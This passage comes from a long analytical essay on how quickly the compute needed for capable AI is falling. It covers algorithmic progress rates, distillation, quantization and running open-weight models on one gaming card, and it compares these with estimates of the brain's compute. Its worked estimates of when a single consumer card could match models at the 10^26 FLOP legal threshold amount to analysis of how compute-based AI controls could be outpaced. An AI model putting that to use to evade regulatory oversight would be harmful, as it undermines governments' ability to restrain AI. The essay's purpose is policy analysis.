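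Data selection also changes what a model is good at. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), suggests that Meta's old Llama 2 probably beats the newer Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008. Few people want that skill, so tests don't measure it. Some of the apparent gain in efficiency therefore comes from training models to learn a narrower range of things.

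Distillation makes the compute figures harder to compare. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which are often more informative than ordinary text. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of the model it copied and took 3% of the compute to train. Researchers normally count only the small model's training, so this appears as a gain of more than 30-fold, even though the large model had to be trained first. Scher includes distilled models on purpose, since people who want to catch up will use whatever is available. Because his rate includes them, it can't show how little compute anyone would need to reach an ability that no existing model has.

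Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the learning method itself has improved much more slowly than the headline rates. Leaving aside the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he estimates the total improvement since 2018 at less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He attributes the rest of the headline gains to better data, distillation, methods for handling longer texts, and engineering that keeps chips busy. The gains from keeping chips busy are limited, because a chip can't be in use more than 100% of the time.

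He thinks the eight-month halving is mostly an artefact of scale. If developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their training runs, the advantage over LSTMs would still have grown every year, and it would have shown up as progress in a study comparing new models with old ones. One commenter replied that Ho's data include many Transformers from later years, so the fit should show whether newer ones did better with the same compute. Ho has largely accepted the point about scale but doesn't think it explains everything. He notes that models kept improving in 2025 while training compute hardly grew, and he thinks better data is a likelier cause.

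Byrnes also rejects a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that efficiency rises about 4-fold a year, which would come to 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes suspects Amodei is counting some gains twice. When a company buys more chips, the chips often spend more time waiting for each other, and engineers have to win back the lost speed. Anyone who already counts the new chips at full speed shouldn't count the engineers' work as a further gain. Byrnes admits he has never trained a language model. Another commenter listed 15 recent techniques missing from the experiments Byrnes relies on, including a training method called Muon that may save a factor of two by itself.

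As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a training program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In three hours on eight H100s, it trains a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's best model of 2019, for $73. OpenAI's original run cost about $43,000. Byrnes used his judgment to split the 600-fold saving into factors of roughly 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning methods, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from data. Excluding hardware, the cost fell about a hundredfold in seven years, halving about every 13 months. A gaming card with a fifth of an H100's speed could do the same training in about five days.

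### From the largest models to one gaming card

GPT-2 is a long way from any model that could cause a catastrophe. Suppose instead that someone wanted to train a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today, the size at which California's law applies. A gaming card rated at 10^14 FLOP/s, half the speed of an RTX 5090, and kept 40% busy performs

10^14 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP

in a year. The model is about 80,000 times out of reach. If the hardware stays the same and the compute needed falls by a factor *r* every year, the gap closes after log(80,000) ÷ log(*r*) years.

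| Rate | What it describes | Fall per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up with known test scores, 2023–25 | 57× | 3 |
| MIRI, median | The same | 16× | 4 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All stages of training | 10× | 5 |
| Ho and colleagues, as usually rounded | Predicting text, 2012–23 | 3× | 10 |
| Forethought, from Gundlach's data | Predicting text at a fixed 10^18 FLOP | 1.9× (13-month halving) | 18 |
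| Patel and Han | Easy test questions at 10^19 FLOP, 2019–25 | 1.57× | 25 |

The gap would take about 27 years to close on the slower reading of Gundlach's data, a halving every 20 months. The rate remains unsettled in recent papers. *The Closing Window* (August 2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives the whole range from 3-fold to 60-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) pools four estimates, including Ho's rate and the nine-month halving for image classifiers.

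These dates extrapolate from past rates and are not forecasts. The 3-year answer assumes that developers can repeat, almost three times over, a rate that Scher measured over about two years. It also assumes there are larger models to learn from. The 10-year answer uses a rate that rose with the size of training runs, but the card's run would stay at about 10^21 FLOP. The slower rates come from small runs, but most of the gain behind the 18-year answer came from a single architecture change. Eighteen years could be far too long if another change that large occurs, or far too short if none does.

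Memory is also an obstacle. With the usual methods, a card with 32 gigabytes can train a model of about 2 billion parameters, and in a year it could train that model on about 100 billion tokens. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today has far more parameters, so matching it on such a card would require fitting its abilities into a much smaller model or training with less memory. Progress must also stop at some point, and we can't infer that point from the rates.

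Other assumptions make the estimates too long. Cards will get faster, and a determined group could buy more than one. Ten cards running for a year would shorten the 10-year estimate by two years, if they could work together efficiently. Legislators chose the 10^26 FLOP threshold, and a dangerous model might need much less compute than that, or much more.

### Progress without large computers

All these rates come from a period when the compute used to train notable models was growing about 4-fold a year. If governments stopped that growth or closed the largest clusters, research would continue under very different conditions.

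*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article for Epoch AI, describes a University of Chicago team's attempt to separate improvements that need large compute from those that don't. The team added several known improvements to a small version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three improvements that work at any size together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. The team estimates from published literature that improvements that need scale, chiefly the Transformer, cut it by factors of 10 to 50.

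Improvements that depend on large scale are also harder to discover through small experiments. In 2019 a researcher proposed multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model uses while it processes a long text. Early tests used small models that had memory to spare, so the method seemed to offer little until models grew. Someone who could run only small experiments might have dropped it.

Josephson cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of progress under a shortage of chips. US export rules kept it from buying the best ones. Yet it trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million on faster chips for Llama 3.1. But V3 has 671 billion parameters, and the methods that helped it most work best at that size. DeepSeek had less compute than Meta but still thousands of times more than a hobbyist.

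Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could improve itself, doubts that large experiments matter so much. He points out that progress hasn't slowed even though labs now do fewer training runs at the largest scale, and that researchers can often predict from smaller tests what will work. Josephson answers that a "small" test at a leading lab may use hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many effects of scale.

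Forethought concludes that a cap on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer than the 3-fold yearly fall in required compute suggests, because much of that fall depended on runs getting larger. It expects training by trial and error, the source of the biggest recent gains in reasoning, to depend on scale as well, since a model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from success. The evidence is only suggestive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them, so freezing compute would eventually stop progress. The paper also notes that researchers who knew they would never get larger machines might work on getting more out of small ones, as some university groups already do. Past progress at small scale could then be slower than future progress, because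 the best-funded researchers have had little reason to work on small models.

The improvements most useful to someone with a gaming graphics card are also the easiest to find without a cluster. Patel and Han got their largest gain from selecting better training text, and anyone can test a new selection on a small model in a few days. They cite a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI systems doing research could make this kind of progress by trying one selection after another. A freeze would hurt distillation more, since nobody could train stronger models to learn from, but people could still distill from the open-weight models they had already downloaded.

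## Running last year's best model on one gaming card

The owner of a gaming card can download an open-weight model instead of training one. How capable their AI can be then depends mostly on how good a model fits in about 32 gigabytes of memory.

### How far behind the card is

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming card with the best models of any kind. For the first group, it included models with up to 28 billion parameters while the top card was Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has 24 gigabytes of memory, and up to 40 billion after the RTX 5090 replaced it. It then drew a trend line through each group's scores and measured how many months the small models' line was behind the other.

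| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of tests, including the two above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two anonymous answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0 32B, released by the South Korean company LG in July 2025, is a typical case. It scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond and 82% on MMLU-Pro. OpenAI's o1, a leading model when it came out seven months earlier, scored 75% and 84%.

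Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than on those tests. The lag is longest on LM Arena, which has no fixed list of questions to prepare for.

Open-weight models too large for a gaming card are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models of any size had trailed the best closed models, whose owners keep the parameters secret, by an average of four months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

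Another 2026 comparison, covering 17 tests, found a larger gap. It measured how long open-weight models took to match a score after a closed model first reached it. The lag was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Some of the difference may come from outside companies running the open models badly, and some of the "private" tests were not fully private. Still, one would expect this pattern if developers had tuned their models to the public tests.

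The best open-weight model that fits on one gaming card can't be closer to the frontier than the best open-weight model of any size. In February 2026 Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, which fits on an RTX 5090. It scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index, while OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 147.3, so the Qwen model was at least about ten months behind the frontier. Both scores are uncertain by several points.

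Other results from 2026 look better for the card. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported that Qwen3.5 27B had matched GPT-5's medium reasoning setting. GPT-5 was then eight months old. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, released in August, came within one point of GLM-5.2, an open model with 753 billion parameters, according to Simon Willison's *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026). GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4, released in March, as yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) shows. By that chain of scores, the card was only a little over five months behind.

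Two months later Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index, basing 60% of it on tests with private questions or answers. Claude Opus 5.5 led the new version with 58 points. Qwen3.8 27B, which had been about ten points behind the best model on the old version, scored 20, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*. The new index also has harder tasks, so tuning to public tests doesn't explain the whole drop. But if even the largest open models are eight to ten months behind on private tests, the best model that runs on a gaming card in late 2026 is probably closer to a year behind than to five months.

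### Making a large model fit

Developers usually publish parameters as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. Quantization rounds them to a coarser scale. A common four-bit scheme splits the parameters into small blocks, chooses a step size for each block, and stores every parameter as a whole number of steps from −8 to 7. If the step is 0.1, a parameter of 0.23 becomes 2, which the program reads back as 0.2. Some parameters become slightly too high and others slightly too low, so the errors largely cancel when the model adds up thousands of products. With the step sizes included, each parameter takes about 0.54 bytes.

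Qwen3.8 27B takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, more than any gaming card holds. At 0.54 bytes it would take 14.6. The four-bit version comes to about 17, according to Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*, probably because some parts stay at higher precision. The card also needs room for a cache of intermediate results for every token so far, which spares it from recalculating them. Epoch AI's estimate allows about 7 gigabytes for a cache of 8,000 tokens and 2 for the software:

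17 + 7 + 2 = 26 gigabytes, out of 32.

If the text grows to 20,000 tokens, a normal length for a model that reasons before it answers, the cache takes 16 gigabytes and the total no longer fits on the card. Many newer models need a much smaller cache, so Qwen3.8 can probably handle longer texts than estimated here.

An RTX 5090 reads its memory at 1.8 terabytes a second. Each token requires reading 17 gigabytes, so the card can produce at most about 105 tokens a second. Tom's Hardware found that software bottlenecks can keep a card well below its potential. But Qwen3.8 can predict several tokens ahead and check them in a single pass, which raises the limit when the predictions are right.

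Rounding can go further. A ternary model limits each parameter to −1, 0 or 1 times a shared step, which takes about 1.6 bits. The company PrismML made a ternary version of Qwen3.8 27B called Bonsai 2, which Bartlett tested on an older gaming card in *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field* (2026). Bonsai 2 took up 7.2 gigabytes and ran 1.8 times as fast as the four-bit version, but it got only 12 of 47 test cases right, while the four-bit version got 19. This was one hobbyist's small test, and all the losses came from one part of it. Langner's *Ternary Bonsai 2.5* (2026) describes a successor that takes up just under 6 gigabytes.

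Even milder quantization may do damage that short tests miss. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, reports that an earlier Qwen model earned back the price of his card within three months in his software business, but that he couldn't trust it to work unsupervised. It got stuck in loops and made things up, especially when he quantized it enough to fit on a consumer card.

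Distillation can make a model that fits on the card more capable without adding parameters. A large model works through many problems and writes out its reasoning, developers throw away the wrong answers, and the small model learns to predict the rest token by token. In January 2025 DeepSeek distilled its 671-billion-parameter model R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, raising the small model's score on GPQA-Diamond from 47% to 62%. A university team reached 60% with s1-32B by training the same Qwen model on 1,000 worked examples. Better-funded developers also train on data from other companies' models. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used data from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 in the last stage of training its first model, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

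A mixture-of-experts model reduces the work done per token, but not the memory needed. Much of the model consists of separate blocks, called experts, and a small network picks a few of them for each token. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini has 26 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion different ones per token. The card must still hold all 26 billion, because the next token may need other experts, but it reads far less data per token. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which has this design, produces up to 256 tokens a second on an RTX 5090, according to NVIDIA. That figure must be for the 20-billion-parameter version, since the larger one doesn't fit on the card.

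Inkling 2 Mini also runs half of its layers three times for each token, which adds computation without adding stored parameters. This suits a gaming card, which is usually limited by memory before computing speed. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports that the model scores 20 points, the same as Qwen3.8 27B, with about a third as much arithmetic per task.

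A computer can also keep the experts that a token doesn't need in its ordinary memory, which is slower but cheaper. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) reports that Axel Labs ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 748 billion parameters, this way on a single RTX 4090 in December 2026. Even at four bits per parameter, the model fills 374 gigabytes, several times the memory of a normal gaming PC. But it scores 32 on the new index, according to 杨's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), well above any model that fits on the card itself. An owner who buys enough memory and accepts slower answers can therefore shorten the lag.

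### Ability per parameter

Better training keeps raising what a model of a given size can do. Xiao and colleagues, a team at Tsinghua University that also develops small models, called this trend the densing law in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024). They define

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters,

where effective parameters means the size that a model from a fixed reference family would need to get the same test scores. A model with 3 billion parameters that does as well as a 9-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Among open models released from 2023 onwards, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months.

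The result depends heavily on which tests are used. On the old Artificial Analysis index, Qwen3.8 27B nearly matched GLM-5.2 with a twenty-eighth of the parameters, two months after GLM-5.2 came out. The densing law predicts a reduction in parameters of about a third over that time. The difference is partly because GLM-5.2's developers weren't trying to make it as small as possible, and tuning to tests may also have contributed. Qwen scores much lower relative to the best models on the new index, so using that index would give a quite different density.

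The trend also can't continue for long. After five more years at this rate, a model as capable as Qwen3.8 27B would have about 90,000 parameters, which could store almost no facts.

Researchers have measured how much information language models can store per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, trained models on biographies of invented people so they could calculate exactly how much information the texts contained. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Rounding the parameters to eight bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding to four bits cut it to about 0.7 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

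If each parameter stores 2 bits, 90,000 parameters hold 22 kilobytes, or about ten pages of plain text, and Qwen3.8's 27 billion hold nearly 7 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters would be enough for all of English Wikipedia and the textbooks, so the need to store general knowledge doesn't keep a capable model from fitting on a gaming card. It could be a tighter limit on a phone. Facts that rarely appear in the training text also take more parameters to store.

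Facts seem to be harder to compress than reasoning. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reports that Inkling Small, with 276 billion parameters, beats a related model more than three times its size on several reasoning and coding tests but does worse on factual knowledge. Qwen3.8 27B scores −6 on a test that rewards right answers and penalises invented ones, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026).

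### Looking facts up

A model doesn't have to store a fact that it can look up. The compressed text of English Wikipedia takes up about 25 gigabytes on a disk. A disk is too slow for parameters but fast enough for an article that the model needs once. DeepMind's 2021 model RETRO has 7.5 billion parameters and searches a database of 2 trillion tokens as it processes text. It predicted text about as well as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and no database.

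Andrej Karpathy took the idea furthest in 2025 with his "cognitive core", a model of a few billion parameters that sacrifices as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible to be able to reason and use tools. It wouldn't store the date William the Conqueror's reign ended, but it would recognise the name and look the date up. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that October, Karpathy argued that today's models are so large partly because most of their training text is poor and they use parameters to memorise it. He thought that with better text, about a billion parameters could be enough for a very good core. At four bits each, those parameters would take up half a gigabyte, which would fit easily on a phone.

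Patel wondered why a core would need even that many, given how fast models were shrinking. Karpathy answered that it has to keep some basic knowledge, because a model that looked everything up couldn't get any thinking done. That need for basic knowledge is also the main reason to doubt that lookup removes the minimum size altogether. A chemist who has never heard of a reaction won't think of searching for it, and many discoveries come from noticing that something known in one field solves a problem in another. No one knows how much knowledge a mind needs before it can ask good questions.

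Small models in 2026 also lack more than factual knowledge. Only about 20% of the new Artificial Analysis index directly tests recall, so failing every recall question would account for at most 20 of the 38 points by which Qwen3.8 trails Claude Opus 5.5. The rest of the gap comes from tasks such as programming, office work and scientific research on a computer. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, which has 15 billion parameters in total, scores 11 points, the most of any open model that does less than 4 billion parameters' worth of arithmetic per token. Inkling 2 Mini scores higher, but its repeated layers put it above that limit. This doesn't refute Karpathy, because knowledge also helps with practical tasks, but nobody has yet built the core he describes.

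### Spending more compute on each answer

A model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, however hard the question is. If it writes out intermediate steps, it can build on earlier results and correct mistakes, so it can solve problems that it couldn't solve in one go. Qwen3.8 27B has several reasoning settings, which Artificial Analysis tested separately:

| Reasoning setting | Score | Minutes per task |
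|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 13.3 |
| Low | 16 | 19.7 |
| Medium | 18 | 23.3 |
| Extra high | 20 | 28.8 |

The first six extra minutes add six points, while the last five and a half add only two. Another way to use extra compute is to let the model try many times, which works well if something can check the answers, as a computer can with a program or a proof. More attempts won't help if the model never succeeds, but a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

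This extra work offsets part of the savings from the smaller size. Qwen3.8 27B outscores Inkling Small by 20 points to 13 with a tenth of the parameters, but it writes about 110,000 tokens per task. Inkling Small writes 37,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), and uses only 12 billion parameters per token, so Qwen does nearly seven times as much arithmetic. Companies that serve millions of users would rather run something cheaper. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap closed model from OpenAI, scores 28 at $0.15 per task, while renting Qwen3.8 costs $3.53.

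The owner of a gaming card pays much less than that. At 105 tokens a second, 110,000 tokens take about 17 minutes and use 0.17 kilowatt-hours, which costs a few cents. Someone who wants a single answer and can wait therefore gets a better result from a small model for almost nothing by letting it reason at length. The extra computing time matters much more to someone who wants thousands of copies working at once, since each copy needs several times as much.

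## The human brain: general intelligence on 20 watts

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses about 20 watts, roughly a thirtieth of what a top gaming graphics card draws. People use it to learn languages, run companies and work out the laws of physics. So general reasoning is physically possible in an object of that size on that much power.

The brain proves only that living cells can produce general intelligence on 20 watts. It doesn't establish whether silicon chips could do the same on 20 watts, or at all, or when engineers might manage it. An adult brain has also learned for decades, using a structure that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so its power use is a poor guide to what training such a system would require.

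To compare a brain with a computer, we have to express the brain's work in FLOP/s, although neurons don't do arithmetic on decimal numbers. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to do this. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to do any cognitive task a brain can do. He compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you can study is made of steel. You might learn that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not whether fewer would do.

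### Counting the brain's signals

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the work of the brain's parts. The brain has about 100 billion neurons. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse, or spike, along a fibre to its synapses, where the spike raises or lowers the voltage of other neurons. The number of signals is then

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second.

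Many older estimates assumed about 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith's rate is much lower, mainly because spikes use energy. According to one study he cites, if neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, averaged 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

In the simplest model, a spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP to compute. At a real synapse the effect builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and one researcher estimates that modeling this takes 40 FLOP per spike. Carlsmith allows up to 100, so modeling all the brain's synapses would take 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

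A model must also compute when each neuron fires. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, takes about a million FLOP to simulate one neuron for one second, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. A simpler model that reproduces many of the same firing patterns needs about a hundredth as much compute, and Carlsmith thinks even simpler models might need only 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

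Learning adds to the compute required, because synapses change with experience. If the brain learns by something like the method that trains neural networks, several of the experts Carlsmith consulted would expect learning to roughly double the total. But neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns. Carlsmith also considered other signals, such as chemicals that spread between cells, and concluded that they are mostly too slow or too imprecise to add much compute.

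The whole method could be far off if it counts the wrong parts. Carlsmith illustrates this with Nvidia's V100 chip, which has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 clock cycles per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and arrive at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, 200,000 times its real performance. Counting synapses could overestimate the brain's compute in the same way.

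The estimate could also be too low. One team needed a seven-layer neural network to predict the output of a detailed model of a single neuron, and running one such network per neuron would take about 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives this result little weight, since a smaller network might do nearly as well. He notes, however, that scientists have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

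### Estimates from function, energy and traffic

The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec chose the retina, which processes images before they leave the eye. About a million nerve fibres carry the result to the brain. Moravec assumed that each fibre reports on edges or motion in its patch of the image ten times a second, and he knew from his work on robot vision that each such report takes about 100 calculations:

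1,000,000 fibres × 10 reports per second × 100 calculations = 10^9 calculations per second.

The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up the retina estimate gives 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It can also anticipate where a moving object will be. Newer neural networks that predict the retina's output imply 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain, though Carlsmith suspects these networks are much larger than necessary.

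Carlsmith (2020) also estimates the brain's compute from the visual cortex in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. A program that classifies photographs needs about 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at the ten images a second that people can recognise. Carlsmith assumes that matching human vision takes 100 times as much compute, and that the visual cortex devotes 1% of its capacity to the task. That 1% contains 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so scaling up by neuron count gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith calls these assumptions "very made-up", and other choices give estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

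The brain's energy use comes closer to setting an upper limit on the compute needed to match it. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, and on 20 watts at body temperature the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, and one FLOP can replace each step, then 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain. Neither assumption is certain, but the compute needed is probably far lower, because a single spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy for one bit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist expects this method to substantially overestimate the brain's computation for that reason.

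The communication method measures how fast information moves. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) applied to the brain a supercomputer benchmark that counts how many links in a network a machine can follow per second. Grace treated each synapse as a link and each spike as one trip along it, which gave 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 links per second. The supercomputer Sequoia held the record at the time, with 2.3 × 10^13. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, then found that leading supercomputers perform 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every link they can follow per second. At that ratio, the brain's rate corresponds to 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

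Paul Christiano compared the brain with a single V100 chip instead. By his rough count, the chip moves data at least ten times as fast as the brain, which suggests that the brain performs no more than the chip's 10^14 FLOP/s. His figure is at least 100 times lower than AI Impacts' estimate. Both are based on communication within the brain, but Christiano counted bytes rather than links and compared the brain with a different machine.

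| Estimate | What it rests on | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, mechanism | Signals at synapses and firing of neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Moravec | Edge and motion detection in the retina | 10^14 |
| Newer retina models | Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Carlsmith, visual cortex | A program that classifies photographs | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
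| Carlsmith, energy | Cost of erasing bits | At most 7 × 10^21 |
| AI Impacts | Signal traffic, compared with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Christiano | Signal traffic, compared with a V100 | 10^14 or less |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Simulating the brain in varying detail | 10^15 to 10^43 |

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's range is so wide because it covers emulations at very different levels of detail. In 2008 they estimated the compute needed to emulate a brain, which means reproducing its internal workings as well as its abilities. They put it at 10^15 FLOP/s if the emulation treats groups of neurons as units, 10^18 if it simulates every spike, and 10^43 if it follows the random behaviour of single molecules. Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs to behave like the original. An AI that only has to do the same tasks could leave out most of that detail.

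### What Carlsmith concludes

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. One H100 reaches 10^15 at its peak, as would five top gaming cards together. The fastest phones can reach 10^13, the low end of his mechanistic range, and it would take about 500 gaming cards to reach the high end, 10^17. The largest clusters of 2026 reach about 10^21, so by his odds they are very probably already fast enough to match the brain.

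The figures are for how much speed would be enough with software that nobody may know how to write. Carlsmith finds the reasons to go below his mechanistic range more convincing than the reasons to go above it, but he notes that it's easier to show that an amount is enough than that it's necessary. Steven Byrnes goes further and argues that a gaming PC would be enough.

### Memory and wiring

A computer can be fast enough and still have far too little memory. If each synapse stores about one byte, the brain holds 100 to 1,000 terabytes, which is 3,000 to 30,000 times what fits on a gaming card. Reading that much data is also slow. Even with 100 terabytes attached, a card that reads 1.8 terabytes a second would take almost a minute to go through all the synapses once. Each synapse in the brain carries a signal every one to ten seconds on average, so the card would run roughly 5 to 50 times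 slower than the brain, no matter how fast it does arithmetic.

The engineer Jacob Cannell estimates in his essay *Brain Efficiency* that one GPU from 2021 could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at the brain's own speed, but has less than a thousandth of the memory the network needs. About 1,000 GPUs could hold the network, and they would be fast enough to run about 1,000 copies of it at once. If he's right, the first brain-like AI will run as many copies on a cluster, rather than as a single copy on someone's PC.

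But an AI may need to store far less than the number of synapses suggests. Neurons are unreliable, and the brain seems to use many of them to do the work of one. Carlsmith cites a finding that the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons varies in only about ten independent ways. He says with more time he would have looked into this before anything else, because it could greatly reduce his estimates.

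An AI might also not need a counterpart to every part of the brain. The cerebellum, which helps control movement, contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, yet a few people are born without one. Some reports describe their intelligence as only mildly affected, though other researchers dispute this. Leaving out the cerebellum would save less compute than its neuron count suggests, because it accounts for only a tenth of the brain's mass and probably a modest share of its synapses.

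Language models are further evidence that a mind can store knowledge more compactly than the brain does. The largest open-weight models have about a hundredth as many parameters as the brain has synapses, using the low estimate of the synapse count, yet they store more facts than any person knows. This doesn't show how much memory general reasoning needs, since people can still do things that these models can't.

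### Whether evolution left room for improvement

Cannell argues that the brain is already close to the best that physics allows. If so, a much smaller machine, or one using much less power, couldn't match it. He treats each synapse as an analogue multiplier that represents a number by an amount of electric charge. Random noise disturbs the charge, so a precise result takes many charged particles, about 100,000 for the precision of an 8-bit number. From this he calculates that the brain's synapses need at least 0.1 to 1 watt, and he gets a similar minimum for sending signals along its fibres. He puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts, so by his estimates evolution left little room for improvement.

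He explains the brain's slowness in the same way. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, a million times slower than a chip's clock, but a brain running at a chip's speed would use about 10 megawatts and become hotter than the surface of the sun.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had instead claimed that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Cannell replies in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that a millionfold improvement in efficiency would leave about one electronvolt per signal, too little for an ordinary computer to do reliably what a synapse does. He grants that computers that avoid erasing information might work with that little energy, but expects them to be impractical in other ways.

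Cannell's physics has not held up well. In 2023 a reader organised a contest to check it, and the contest drew more than 100 detailed comments. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the main objections. Cannell treated a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumed that each tile must spend energy to copy a bit to the next. Byrnes, one of the winners, objected that the voltage on a short wire rises everywhere at practically the same time, so the tiles don't need to copy bits to each other.

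Another commenter tested the claim on a real product, a 100-metre coaxial cable. With one watt going in, the cable loses 0.906 watts as heat and can carry up to 160 billion bits a second:

0.906 watts ÷ (1.6 × 10^11 bits per second × 100,000 millimetres) ≈ 6 × 10^−17 joules per bit per millimetre.

That is more than 100 times below the minimum that Cannell had proposed. The example shows that Cannell's minimum isn't a law of physics. It doesn't show that a chip or a brain could use so little energy, because a coaxial cable is much too thick for either. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, an essay by another critic, also rejects his energy analysis. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, came away "much more skeptical" but still thinks that many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs are sensible.

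Even if Cannell were right about the energy, his argument would do little to rule out a small but dangerous AI. Evolution had to build the brain from cells, fit it through the birth canal and feed it on what a person could find to eat. A gaming PC can draw 30 times as much power as the brain. Cannell's limit would matter more for a phone, which draws about 5 watts. A phone as efficient as the brain could run only about a quarter of a brain at full speed.

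*Brain Efficiency* also leaves out how efficient the brain's learned methods are, such as those people use to discover new theories. In his later essay, Cannell argues that software is unlikely to suddenly improve by many orders of magnitude, because evolution found similar solutions in several distant lineages and researchers have since rediscovered them. But he is arguing against a jump within days or weeks, and software could still improve that much over several decades.

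### A lifetime of learning as a training run

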